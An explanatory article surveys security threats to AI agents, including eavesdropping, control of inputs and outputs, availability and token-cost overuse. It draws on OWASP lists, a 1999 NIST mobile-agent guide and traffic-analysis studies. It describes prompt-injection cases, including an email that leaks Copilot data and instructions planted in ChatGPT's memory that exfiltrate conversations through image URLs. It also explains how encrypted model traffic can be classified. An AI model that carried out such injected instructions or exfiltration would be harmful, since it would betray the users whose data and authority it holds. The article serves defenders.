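# Security threats to AI agents: eavesdropping, control of inputs and outputs, availability and resource overuse

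## What an AI agent is and what there is to attack

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The software lets the model call tools, such as a web search or an email account, and feeds each result back until the model gives a final answer or the software reaches a limit. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, borrow the programmer Simon Willison's shorter definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

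An agent needs access to accounts, files and often money to be useful, which gives other people reasons to interfere with it. They may want to eavesdrop on it, control what it reads or does, stop it, or run up its bill. Computer security has dealt with all of these threats for decades, but the target is new. An agent is a program that takes its instructions in ordinary language from a stream of text that strangers can add to. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own machine, appeared in November 2025. Pirch and colleagues report that within about six months it had accumulated more than 100 entries in the public register of software vulnerabilities, five of them critical.

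### The loop, step by step

An AI agent might work as an office assistant at a small firm, where it reads the firm's email, looks up suppliers on the web, keeps notes between sessions, and places orders of up to €500 each without asking anyone. The office manager might type a request for it to find a cheaper source of printer toner and order two boxes.

1. The host, meaning the software that runs the loop, assembles the context. This is everything the model will read on this call: the firm's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the assistant's notes from earlier sessions, and the manager's request.
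2. The model reads the context and emits a tool call, a structured request that gives a tool's name and its arguments. Here it might ask for a search of the mailbox for the last toner invoice.
3. The host executes the call, using the mailbox password that it holds.
4. The host appends the call and its result to the history and sends the whole history back to the model, which emits another call (a web search for toner prices, say) or a final answer.

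According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own." The developer's own software runs most tools. Anthropic's servers run a few, including web search, and can run several searches before returning anything to the developer. A firm that wants to check each search before it happens therefore has to know where its tools run.

Step 4 has a lasting effect because the host resends the earlier messages with every new call. A sentence from a web page that arrives at the third call is still in the model's input at the thirtieth, unless the host has shortened the history in between. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage servers, lists this re-entry of results as the first of three properties that matter for security. The other two are that the model chooses its tools and arguments at run time, and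 that many agents carry memory from one session to the next, so a single planted instruction can persist into later sessions. Pirch and colleagues warn that shortening the history may not remove such an instruction, because the summary may preserve it.

The assistant's channels look like this:

| | Channel | Who outside the firm can touch it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Standing instructions, tool descriptions, staff requests | Nobody, unless a tool's supplier or an intruder alters them |
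| Reads | Email and attachments | Anyone who knows the address |
| Reads | Web pages, search results, error messages | Whoever runs the site or can post on it |
| Writes | Calls to the model's provider | The provider and any intermediary; others on the network see encrypted traffic |
| Writes | Web requests, including addresses and search terms | The site or search company that receives them |
| Writes | Emails, orders, replies to staff | The recipients |
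| Stores | Notes between sessions | Anyone whose text the assistant copies into them |
| Stores | History, logs, passwords | Nobody directly |
| Spends | Tokens (the pieces of text by which providers bill), search fees, time | Anyone who can make a task longer |
| Spends | The firm's money, up to €500 an order | Anyone who can influence an order |

Email is a real route of attack. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

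### The vocabulary of security

*Information security*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, gives the definition in US law, under which protecting information means providing confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality is "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", and the assistant loses it if a supplier learns what a rival quoted. Integrity is "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", which fails if someone changes the bank details in the assistant's notes. Availability is "timely and reliable access to and use of information", which the firm lacks when the assistant stops responding.

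*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, makes the same division. The violations it lists are unauthorised release, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication was that the intruder might be an otherwise legitimate user of the system. An agent can also be attacked by someone who is not a user, such as a hostile toner supplier whose page the assistant has good reason to read.

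A threat model states what an attacker can do, and so also which attackers a defence does not address. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) describes the usual threat model for the internet, in which the computers at both ends are uncompromised and the attacker has nearly complete control of the network between them. *Flowsh* (2026), which proposes a safer command line for agents, nearly reverses these assumptions. Its adversary cannot see or alter the traffic between host and model, but can tamper with some of the data that tools return and observe some effects of tool calls. For the office assistant, that adversary is the supplier who writes the web page. The model excludes anyone eavesdropping on the office network, so a defence that works under it is not guaranteed to stop them.

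A trust boundary is a line between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. According to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, data that crosses it may need checking or blocking. The supplier's page crosses a trust boundary when the host copies it into the context. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a design for agents that write code, assigns trust by origin. The user's request, the developer's standing instructions and the user's private settings are trusted, while file contents, command output and any settings that a project contributor can edit are not.

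The trusted computing base is the set of all hardware and software mechanisms that enforce the security policy (NIST, *trusted computing base (TCB)*). If part of it fails, the policy may fail too. Papers disagree on whether the model belongs in it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the ways attackers can reach agents, includes the model's weights and standing instructions in the base, but also calls the model an untrusted generator of code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, puts the model outside the base and treats it as a possible attacker of the base. Pirch and colleagues also distrust the model completely.

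The disagreement is partly about whether "trusted" describes the components on which a system's security does depend or those on which it should. If the assistant's €500 spending limit is a sentence in the standing instructions, the firm is relying on the model to enforce it, so the model is in the trusted computing base whether or not anybody intended that. If the host checks each order against the limit and refuses the larger ones, the model can be left out of the trusted computing base for that rule. Checking in the host looks clearly better for a rule this simple. It also covers causes other than an outside attacker, which is why *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines the objective as preventing prohibited actions whatever their cause.

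The host's check on orders is a small reference monitor, a component that checks every requested action against a policy before the action happens. A reference monitor must be impossible to bypass, resistant to tampering, and small enough for people to verify. Covering every action matters most, because a monitor on the ordering tool achieves little if the assistant can also place an order by email. The monitor must also base its decisions on the policy rather than the conversation. For example, *AGATE* (2026), a defence that tracks where an agent's data came from, gives no weight to a model's own statement that someone has approved an action.

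Least privilege is the rule that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (Saltzer and Schroeder). For example, an assistant that orders toner does not need permission to change the firm's payroll.

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own authority on someone else's behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts the accident behind the term, which happened in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, kept usage statistics in its own directory and had permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission, the operating system let it write to the file, and the billing information was lost.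 The compiler was acting on authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's request, and had no way to keep them apart. The office assistant becomes a confused deputy if a stranger's email leads it to spend the firm's money.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a file and grants the right to use it. With capabilities, the compiler would have written debugging output only where the user's token allowed. This works well when the program receives the user's file name in a dedicated input field. An agent has no such field, because a request can appear anywhere in what it reads.

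### Five concerns, and the lines between them

Eavesdropping means learning from an agent's communications without changing them. Rescorla and Korver call this a passive attack, in which the attacker reads from the network but does not write to it. Encryption hides the content of messages but not everything about them. Saltzer and Schroeder counted "traffic analysis", the inference of content from patterns of use, as a form of unauthorised release. An agent produces more traffic to analyse than a single question and answer would, because each step of its loop produces messages whose number, size and timing vary with the task.

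Exfiltration also breaches confidentiality, but it is an active attack in which the attacker gets the system to send protected data out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in ChatGPT's app for Mac computers. The attacker used text in an untrusted document or website to plant instructions in the app's long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server inside the web address of an invisible image. Encrypting the connection would not have helped, since the attacker's server was the intended recipient. Agents are vulnerable to this attack because they act with delegated authority. If an assistant already has permission to read the user's mail and contact websites, the attacker only needs to make it send the mail to a website the attacker controls.

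*Flowsh* points out that a request to a web server reveals the requested address to whoever runs the server. If the office assistant searches a supplier's site for parts for an unannounced product, the supplier learns something without having done anything. This case is borderline, and how to classify it depends on whether the outsider caused the message. If the supplier did not, it is closer to an eavesdropper, and the remedy is to change what the assistant puts into its requests.

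The terms "input control" and "output control" are awkward because each is used for both a threat and a defence. Input control can mean an attacker's power over what the agent reads, as when a supplier hides instructions to AI systems in a product page. It can also mean the defender's checks on that material, as when a host keeps mail from unknown senders out of the agent's context. Output control can likewise mean an attacker's power over what the agent says or does, or the defender's limits on it, such as the €500 check.

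An agent's inputs are vulnerable mainly because instructions and data share one stream. Databases have long been able to mark a customer's name as data, so that nothing in it can run as a command. Language models have no equally firm separation, and all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested fed trusted and untrusted text into one shared context. Even firm separation would not prevent every problem, because a false price on a supplier's page contains no instruction and can still end up in an order.

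Open-ended tasks are a bigger problem for output control. The developer of a phone app knows roughly what the app will do and can ask for permissions when the user installs it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* observes that an agent has no such fixed purpose, because the user supplies the task in a sentence and the task may change along the way. A person or a program has to work out from "find a cheaper source of toner" which sites the agent may visit and whom it may pay.

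Attackers mostly seek control of inputs in order to control outputs, but the first does not guarantee the second. Even if a planted instruction reaches the model and the model issues the command the attacker wanted, the host may refuse to carry it out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does not count that as a violation. An intermediary between the model and the host can also control the output without touching the model's input, by rewriting the reply before it reaches the host.

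Loss of availability stops the work, or delays it until it is useless. With resource overuse, the work may still come out right. For example, the assistant might order the correct toner at a good price, but read four hundred product pages to save three euros. Rescorla and Korver treat the consumption of machine resources as one way to deny service, which made sense when the machine's capacity was fixed and the harm was that other people could not use it. An agent billed by the token can keep serving everyone while the bill grows. None of the three classic properties quite covers that loss, though Microsoft's guide lists computing resources among the assets to protect.

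Both concerns arise because an agent's costs depend on what it reads. Suppose the first call contains *c* tokens and each step adds *k* more. If the host never shortens the history, *n* calls read *nc* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. With 5,000 tokens at the start and 2,000 added per step, ten calls read 140,000 tokens and forty calls read 1.76 million, so four times as many calls read more than twelve times as many tokens. This can happen without an attacker. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of agents caught in endless loops, assumes only normal inputs, such as documents, tickets and web addresses, and step limits or retry caps that are missing or do not cover the part of the program that repeats.

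A step limit is the obvious way to cap spending, but it does so by stopping the work. If the limit is forty steps and a supplier's website can make the assistant waste all forty, the firm avoids further charges but the assistant doesn't order the toner.

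## Threat lists for software agents from 1999 to 2026

In the late 1990s, "agent" often meant a mobile agent, a program that could pause on one computer, move to another over the network and resume there. A customer might send one to several airlines' computers in turn to compare fares and reserve a seat. *Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999), a NIST guide, classified threats by attacker and target. Its model had only two components, the agent and the platform, the environment on each computer that runs visiting agents.

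| Who attacks whom | Threats | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent attacks a platform | Masquerade, denial of service, unauthorised access | A visiting agent uses up the platform's computing power |
| An agent attacks another agent | Masquerade, denial of service, repudiation, unauthorised access | An agent poses as a well-known seller to obtain card numbers |
| A platform attacks an agent | Masquerade, denial of service, eavesdropping, alteration | A platform changes an agent's "sell" message to "buy" |
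| Others attack a platform | Masquerade, unauthorised access, denial of service, copy and replay | Someone captures a buy order and sends it several more times |

Masquerade means claiming someone else's identity, and repudiation means denying afterwards that a transaction took place.

Some of these threats apply to today's agents almost unchanged. Jansen and Karygiannis described an eavesdropper who cannot read any messages but can see where they go. For example, a buying agent sends three messages to a seller's agent, one home, and two more to the seller. The seller's agent contacts a credit-checking agency and then its bank. The eavesdropper can infer from this pattern that a sale went through. Jansen and Karygiannis also noted that if an agent pays for each processor cycle it uses, anyone who floods it with messages costs it money and wastes its time. The same attack applies to today's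 agents, which pay by the token.

Jansen and Karygiannis could draw on established techniques to protect platforms. A platform could isolate each agent in a sandbox, refuse dangerous commands, and check a digital signature to confirm who had signed the code and that nobody had changed it since. It could inspect a signed record of where the agent had been. It could also test the agent's stored data on arrival and grant privileges according to the result, a method called state appraisal. The most demanding option was proof-carrying code, in which the author supplies a mathematical proof that the program obeys the platform's safety rules.

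They called protecting the agent from its platform "a much more difficult problem". A platform has to read an agent's code to run it, and can watch every instruction as it executes. Most proposed defences therefore only detected tampering. For example, the agent could seal its results cryptographically at each stop, a second agent could track its route, or several copies could make the same trip and compare answers. One line of research aimed to let a platform run an encrypted function without learning what it computed, but this would not stop the platform from refusing to run the function.

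In *Security for Mobile Agents*, Farmer, Guttman and Swarup classed several of these goals as impossible in the general case. Nobody can ensure that an untrusted computer will run an agent correctly, and an agent cannot use a secret key on such a computer without exposing it. In their example, an agent collects fares from one airline's computer and moves to a competitor's. The second airline can raise the first one's fares in the agent's memory. The first airline can change the number of seats to reserve from two to 100, so that its rival's cheap flight appears full and later customers have to return to the first airline. They concluded that an agent should make its critical decisions on a neutral machine.

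Today's agent usually has a host that runs on the user's own computer or with a provider the user has chosen, and it fetches the fares without travelling to the airline. The 1999 agent was fixed code, so an airline had to tamper with the program or its data to change its task. Now an airline's web page enters the same context as the customer's request and the rival's fares, and a sentence on that page may be enough to redirect the model. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker has placed in the text it reads. A signature on the host's code does not prevent this, because the attack leaves the code unchanged.

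The closest parallel from the 1990s is corrupted data inside an intact program. Farmer and colleagues described a security agent that collects information on a suspect machine and brings it back to its owner's machine. If the suspect machine swaps the two addresses in the agent's memory, the agent will collect information on its owner's machine and take it to the attacker. State appraisal was meant to catch such changes, but Jansen and Karygiannis reported that its developers doubted it could always tell normal results from deceptive ones. Telling them apart is probably harder when the data are in ordinary language.

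The hostile platform is also still a threat, since a company that rents servers or calls a model over the internet depends on machines it does not control. NIST withdrew Jansen and Karygiannis's guide in 2018 because technology had become "significantly more complex" than the guide assumed.

### The current lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes two lists that apply to agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the one written specifically for them. Its entries are goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure inter-agent communication, cascading failures, human-agent trust exploitation, and rogue agents. OWASP also maintains a separate taxonomy of agentic threats and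 mitigations, which it updated to match this list.

The other list covers all applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the ranking. Prompt injection ranks first, followed by sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, and unbounded consumption. The last four are misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many systems store text for retrieval), and improper output handling.

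Unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth. According to the security company Invicti, the new entry focuses on cost asymmetry, where an attacker spends little to make the victim spend a lot, and on the resources that reasoning models use. The previous edition's entry, OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, applies when an application lets users run a model excessively and without control. It covers outages, slow service, large bills, and theft of a model by collecting enough of its answers to build a copy. "Denial of wallet" is its term for exploiting pay-per-use pricing to impose unsustainable costs. Its remedies include limits on input size, per-user quotas, timeouts, and caps on the number of actions.

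In all six of that entry's attack scenarios, the attacker sends something to the application. They omit attacks through the websites an agent visits, which are an important threat to agents. A supplier's website could keep the office assistant in a loop without the supplier ever contacting the application. A quota for each user would count the wasted calls against the office manager, but a timeout or a cap on actions would still work.

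MITRE, the research organisation where Farmer and colleagues worked, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Some of its entries are much narrower than OWASP's. For example, *SoK* cites LLM Prompt Self-Replication, in which a planted instruction causes the model to copy it so that it returns in later sessions.

Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, argue that classifications usually sort threats by one feature at a time and so obscure the connections between them. Drawing on 66 studies, they describe each threat by four sets of labels, written T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩:

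- S is the surface, meaning the part of the system affected.
- B is the boundary through which the attack enters or spreads.
- P is the security property that it violates.
- A is the architecture, or arrangement of agents, in which researchers have tested it.

Suppose a supplier's web page leads the office assistant to place an unwanted order. S would be reasoning and planning together with action and tools, B the boundary between agent and environment, and P the integrity of actions and authorisation. A would be "single-agent" if researchers had tried the attack only on agents working alone. The label describes where the evidence comes from, and the attack might work just as well on a group of agents.

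The table below matches these lists to the five concerns. Many entries could go in more than one row, and the ATLAS technique is one example from a larger catalogue.

| Concern | Jansen and Karygiannis | OWASP's two lists and MITRE ATLAS | Properties in Baek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | Eavesdropping; inference from message flow | Insecure inter-agent communication | Confidentiality |
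| Control of inputs | Masquerade; false information from other agents; alteration of stored data | Prompt injection; goal hijack; memory and context poisoning; data and model poisoning; vector and embedding weaknesses; LLM Prompt Self-Replication (ATLAS) | Integrity of goals, of state and knowledge, and of interaction and trust |
| Control of outputs | Alteration of messages; unauthorised access; copy and replay | Excessive agency; tool misuse; unexpected code execution; sensitive information disclosure; improper output handling; rogue agents | Integrity of actions and authorisation; confidentiality; physical safety |
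| Availability | Denial of service | Unbounded consumption; cascading failures | Availability |
| Resource overuse | Flooding an agent that pays for processor cycles | Unbounded consumption | Availability |

Eavesdropping gets little attention in the OWASP lists. Auth0, which sells login software, describes insecure inter-agent communication as exchanges without proper authentication or integrity, which allow spoofing or interception. Watching the encrypted traffic between a host and its model provider does not fit well under any of the twenty headings. The 2025 entry on unbounded consumption mentions side channels, but in the context of attackers extracting a model's weights and architecture.

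None of the ten headings in the agentic list is about resource overuse, so a team that uses only that list could miss it. Baek and colleagues do include a family of threats called reasoning-loop denial of service, in which inputs trap an agent in excessive thinking or tool use.

### Identity, repudiation and supply chain

Identity is one of three subjects on these lists that have no row in the table. Masquerade appears under all four of the 1999 relations, and identity and privilege abuse is third on OWASP's agentic list. Identity affects control of inputs because the authority of an instruction depends on who gave it, and control of outputs because an agent acts with somebody's credentials. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, point out that an agent operating a graphical interface inherits the user's whole session, so nobody can tell its actions from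 the user's in the logs.

That makes repudiation easier. If the office manager denies ordering forty boxes of toner, a log that shows only the manager's account cannot prove otherwise. Jansen and Karygiannis thought that a platform could not prevent such denials but could keep evidence for resolving them, including those caused by an honest misunderstanding. They also noticed that logging could conflict with availability. Many security policies shut down services once the audit log is full, so an attacker could stop a system by filling its log with failed logins.

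Supply chain attacks reach an agent through components that other people make. In 1999 the worry was that an agent might load part of its own code from another machine and get a version altered to eavesdrop on its transactions. *SoK* gives a modern example, a malicious calculator plugin that waits for certain prompts and then acts with the agent's privileges. A compromised component can raise any of the five concerns, which is a good reason to treat the supply chain as a route of attack rather than a sixth concern.

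### Where researchers have looked

Shahriar and colleagues reviewed 274 papers on agents and security, 86 of them about threats, and could identify the channel of attack in 74. The conversation (the user's request and the standing instructions) accounts for 56.8% of the evaluated attacks. Tool responses appear in 24 papers, the agent's environment (such as web pages, screenshots and files) in 20, and retrieved documents in 17, with some papers counted more than once. Only five papers study messages between agents. No paper attacks reflection, the step in which some agents review their own work. Of 25 papers that provide benchmarks, 14 cover tool responses and none covers messages between agents.

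The survey's explanation is convenience, since testing an attack through the conversation requires no tools, memory or second agent. If that is right, the counts are weak evidence of which routes of attack are most dangerous. For example, only staff can type requests to the office assistant, but anyone who knows its address can email it.

The papers also cover attackers' objectives unevenly. Of the 79 that state an objective, 65.8% include unauthorised actions, 46.8% data exfiltration and 17.7% denial of service. Only 14 papers report the tokens an attack uses or the delay it causes, so there is less evidence on resource overuse. The survey barely covers passive eavesdropping, because it classifies attacks by what the agent reads and an eavesdropper gives the agent no input.

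Baek and colleagues found a similar pattern in 22 studies with public code or data. Most of the attacks were on prompts and reasoning, memory or tools, and most of the targets were single agents. They caution that this pattern describes the studies they selected and does not show a gap in research as a whole.

### Ranking and combining threats

A threat list is useful for prompting checks. A reviewer who had thought only about hostile emails might read OWASP's agentic list and then ask who maintains the office assistant's tools and what can get into its notes.

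The order of the entries is a weaker guide. OWASP (2026) reports that it compared its community's judgement with thousands of real incidents for the latest edition, and that the two did not always match. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third edition running, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that relatively few recorded incidents involve it. Sources also disagree about which risk showed the closest match between votes and incidents. Invicti names sensitive information disclosure, while Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, whom OWASP quotes in its announcement, names excessive agency.

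An attack may be common even if few incidents are recorded, because victims may see an improper payment and never find the web page that caused it. A ranking of threats across thousands of applications also may not apply to any one of them. For example, unbounded consumption mainly threatens availability for a firm that has prepaid for a fixed number of tokens, but it is mainly a financial threat for a firm with no limit on its bill.

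Lists also split multi-step attacks across separate entries. Suppose false bank details from a supplier's page end up in the office assistant's notes, and a month later the assistant uses them to pay an invoice. On OWASP's agentic list, this is partly memory and context poisoning and partly tool misuse. A reviewer who considers each entry separately could decide that the notes are harmless because they only store information, and that the payment tool is safe because it only pays known suppliers.

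Baek and colleagues' four labels would keep the parts of this attack together, but they do not record the order of events. *SoK* records the order in a graph where each arrow represents one step and is marked with the technique used and the conditions required. It also separates goals that give an attacker more leverage, such as persistence and privilege escalation, from final outcomes such as data theft, fraud and resource abuse. A defender can then look for a step that many attacks share. In the attack with false bank details, that step is the payment, and the host could check the account number against the firm's own supplier records before releasing any money.

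## Eavesdropping on encrypted traffic

The office assistant's calls to its model provider are encrypted with Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also protects web addresses that begin with "https". TLS stops people along the route from reading the messages, whether they work for the firm's internet provider, use the same Wi-Fi or monitor the cables for a government. They can still see each packet's size, direction and timing, and usually which server it is going to. A company that decrypts the traffic, such as one running a gateway between the firm and the provider, can read everything, which is a separate problem.

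Packet sizes are informative because encryption hardly changes them. According to Microsoft, an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a constant, leaving compression aside. If a document is sent in one piece, this reveals only its total length. But language models produce text one token at a time, and most chat services stream it, sending each token as soon as it is produced. An eavesdropper can therefore record the length and arrival time of each token. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek's chatbot added a fixed 102 bytes to every token, so packets of 107, 104 and 103 bytes would carry tokens of five, two and one characters.

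Two attacks from 2024 inferred the content of encrypted responses from the size or timing of the traffic. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky trained a language model to guess sentences that fit a sequence of token lengths. According to Microsoft, this attack could reconstruct the response in many cases. Carlini and Nasr could use timing because many services speed up generation by drafting several tokens with little computation and having the main model check them together, which makes predictable text arrive faster. Cloudflare, a network company, responded to the token-length attack by adding random padding to each token. OpenAI's programming interface now puts a varying number of tokens in each packet, which defeats the original version of that attack.

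### Whisper Leak

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations on one chosen topic, the legality of money laundering, which is a less ambitious goal than recovering text. The two Microsoft researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question on this topic, put each version to the target model 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained three kinds of classifier on the packet sizes and the gaps between packets, holding back 20 of the 100 versions for testing. They repeated this for 28 models.

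Their score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, with recall, the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier would score 100%, and random guessing would score about 50% because nearly half of the recorded conversations were on the topic. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and for most of them packet sizes alone were enough. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

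An eavesdropper on a real network would encounter the topic far less often, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a ratio of 10,000 other conversations for every one on money laundering. At that ratio, projected precision was 100% for 17 models when catching a fifth of the targets, and for eight of those models it was still 100% when catching half.

These projections depend almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, the share of conversations on other topics that the classifier flags. Suppose an eavesdropper monitors a million conversations, 100 of them on the topic, and the classifier flags 50 of those 100.

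| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.043% (1 in 2,343) | 50 | 427 | 10.5% |
| 0.01% | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 0.001% | 50 | 10 | 83% |

A test would need tens of thousands of innocent conversations to tell the last two rows apart, and this one probably had about 2,343. Four models have a projected precision of exactly 10.5% at 50% recall, which is what one false alarm in 2,343 conversations would produce, and 2,343 is a fifth of the 11,716 Quora questions. If that is right, "100% precision" means the classifier raised no false alarms in about 2,343 tries. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.13%, at which fewer than 4% of flags would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading. The Quora questions were also a random sample, so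 few of them can have been about subjects close to the target topic, such as tax fraud.

There are also reasons to expect a real eavesdropper to do better. In a longer test on one model, the classifiers kept improving as the training data grew to more than 100,000 recordings. An eavesdropper can also watch the same person over many conversations. Some eavesdroppers do not need high precision. A police force willing to question ten people to find one can work with 10% precision.

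McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and published in November. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined or never answered. OpenAI's fix, which Microsoft adopted for its Azure cloud, adds a field of random text of varying length to each streamed message. Mistral's fix has a similar effect.

Azure's is the only deployed fix for which McDonald and Bar Or give a measured effect. It lowered the score for GPT-4o mini from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the remaining leak "no longer a practical risk". That may be true, but a drop of less than five points is weak evidence for it when so many of the test conversations are on the topic. The false-alarm rate on the padded service would be more useful, but McDonald and Bar Or don't report it.

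### Why agents leak more than chatbots

A chatbot's traffic is mostly a question followed by a steady stream of text, whereas an agent also calls tools, each of which produces its own traffic pattern. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recorded the traffic between a browser and various GPTs, the specialised agents that users build on ChatGPT. A request for an image produced a short text description, a pause and then a large burst of data. A request for a diagram produced text, a single call to an outside service and a long pause. Plain conversation produced a fairly even flow.

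Their attack, AgentPrint, cuts each recording into 1,800 time slices, counts the packets and bytes travelling each way in every slice, and gives the counts to a neural network. They trained and tested it on 7,311 recordings of 50 popular GPTs. It identified the GPT with an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 means perfect precision and recall. That score includes the browser's traffic with other websites during the conversation. With ChatGPT's traffic alone, the score was 0.824.

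Those results are "closed-world", meaning the user was always using one of the 50. In an "open-world" test that also included 166 other GPTs, the score fell only to 0.848. But the other GPTs supplied just 428 recordings, and ChatGPT had more than 750,000 GPTs in October 2024. The base-rate problem from Whisper Leak applies here too, at least for an eavesdropper looking for users of an obscure medical agent. It is less severe for popular agents, because the 50 accounted for about two-thirds of all conversations with the top 500.

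Zhang and colleagues then tried to infer a person's occupation from the agents they use over time. They sorted 923 occupations into 12 groups and counted a guess as correct if the right group was among the top three, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Accuracy was 73.9% for simulated users in occupations where language models are most useful, 58.9% for simulated users across all 923 occupations, and 69.1% for 49 real users. The real users told the researchers which agents they preferred, and nobody captured their traffic, so the 69.1% measures only the step from agents to occupations, not the whole attack.

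GPTs run on OpenAI's servers, so an eavesdropper near the user does not see every website the GPTs contact. An agent on the user's machine contacts websites directly. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) found in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* that research agents visit 70 to 140 domains for each question, in quick succession. Using only the domain names and timing, their attack recovered over 73% of what a prompt asked for and the field it concerned, as measured by a similarity metric they developed. After several sessions by the same synthetic user, it recovered up to 19 of 32 personal traits. The attack still worked with 40% of the visits hidden, but the researchers assume that the user has no virtual private network (VPN) and that domain names are visible.

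A firm that runs an agent on its own computer for privacy can keep documents away from a model provider, but its internet provider can still see which sites the agent visits. This matters little if the agent is comparing toner suppliers, but visits to the sites of a dozen insolvency lawyers could suggest that the firm is in financial trouble.

Groups of agents can be identified too. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) tested three kinds of inference on 60,000 exchanges with ten models and on several thousand runs by teams of two to five agents. Its abstract and results sections give different figures.

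| What the eavesdropper infers | Abstract | Results sections | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of ten models is answering | 97.7% | 95.7% | 10% |
| Which of six categories a prompt belongs to | 76.7% | 67.4% | 17% |
| Which of ten tasks a team is doing | up to 90.7% | 85–86% | 10% |

The number of team runs also differs, with 2,838 in the abstract and 3,970 in the description of the data. The lower accuracies are safer to quote and are still far above chance.

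An eavesdropper can often identify a team's task by watching only one agent. Pouryousef and colleagues identified the task from a single agent's traffic 66.5% of the time when the agents talked directly to one another, and 78% of the time when a central planner coordinated them. They also removed every feature that measured size, leaving only the timing, direction and grouping of packets, and accuracy was still 54% to 59%. Disguising only the size of messages would therefore leave much of the pattern in place.

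It is unclear how well these numbers carry over to commercial services. All the tests were closed-world. The researchers hosted the ten models themselves, and all were small, with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters. The agent teams all used the same 3-billion-parameter model, and their traffic never left the researchers' own server, so it was not affected by network congestion. A classifier trained on one way of organising a team fell from 83% to 52% when tested on the other.

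The model identification may also depend partly on an incidental feature of the software. The smallest burst in a response hardly varied in size for each model, and the ten models had eight different sizes among them. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that the serving software's records may be one cause. A provider could probably hide these differences with a little padding.

### Padding, batching and cover traffic

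There are three main ways to disguise traffic. Padding adds meaningless data to each message, batching sends several tokens together, and cover traffic mixes fake packets with real ones. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three on GPT-4o mini, which they picked because it was vulnerable and hard to protect.

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding (deployed on Azure) | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra data and a changed message format |
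| Batches of five tokens (simulated) | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jerks |
| Fake packets (simulated) | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Batching worked much better on most of the other models tested, and the researchers don't know why GPT-4o mini was an exception. Batching in real services has had mixed results. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 83.5%.

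Random padding does not fully hide the length of an answer. If a service adds between 0 and 32 random characters to each of 300 tokens, an eavesdropper cannot tell how much padding any one token has, but the total padding will be close to 4,800 characters, typically within about 160. Subtracting 4,800 from the observed total gives a fair estimate of the length of an answer that is perhaps 1,350 characters long. Padding every message to the same size avoids this but wastes more data.

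Even perfect padding does not hide when packets are sent. Zhang and colleagues simulated such padding for NetEcho, leaving the eavesdropper with only timing information. The eavesdropper's accuracy over ten medical topics was about 11% for GPT-4o, which is close to guessing, but about 73% for DeepSeek, because DeepSeek generates several tokens at once and the pattern of bursts depends on the text. A provider that uses this kind of acceleration therefore needs batching or cover traffic as well as padding.

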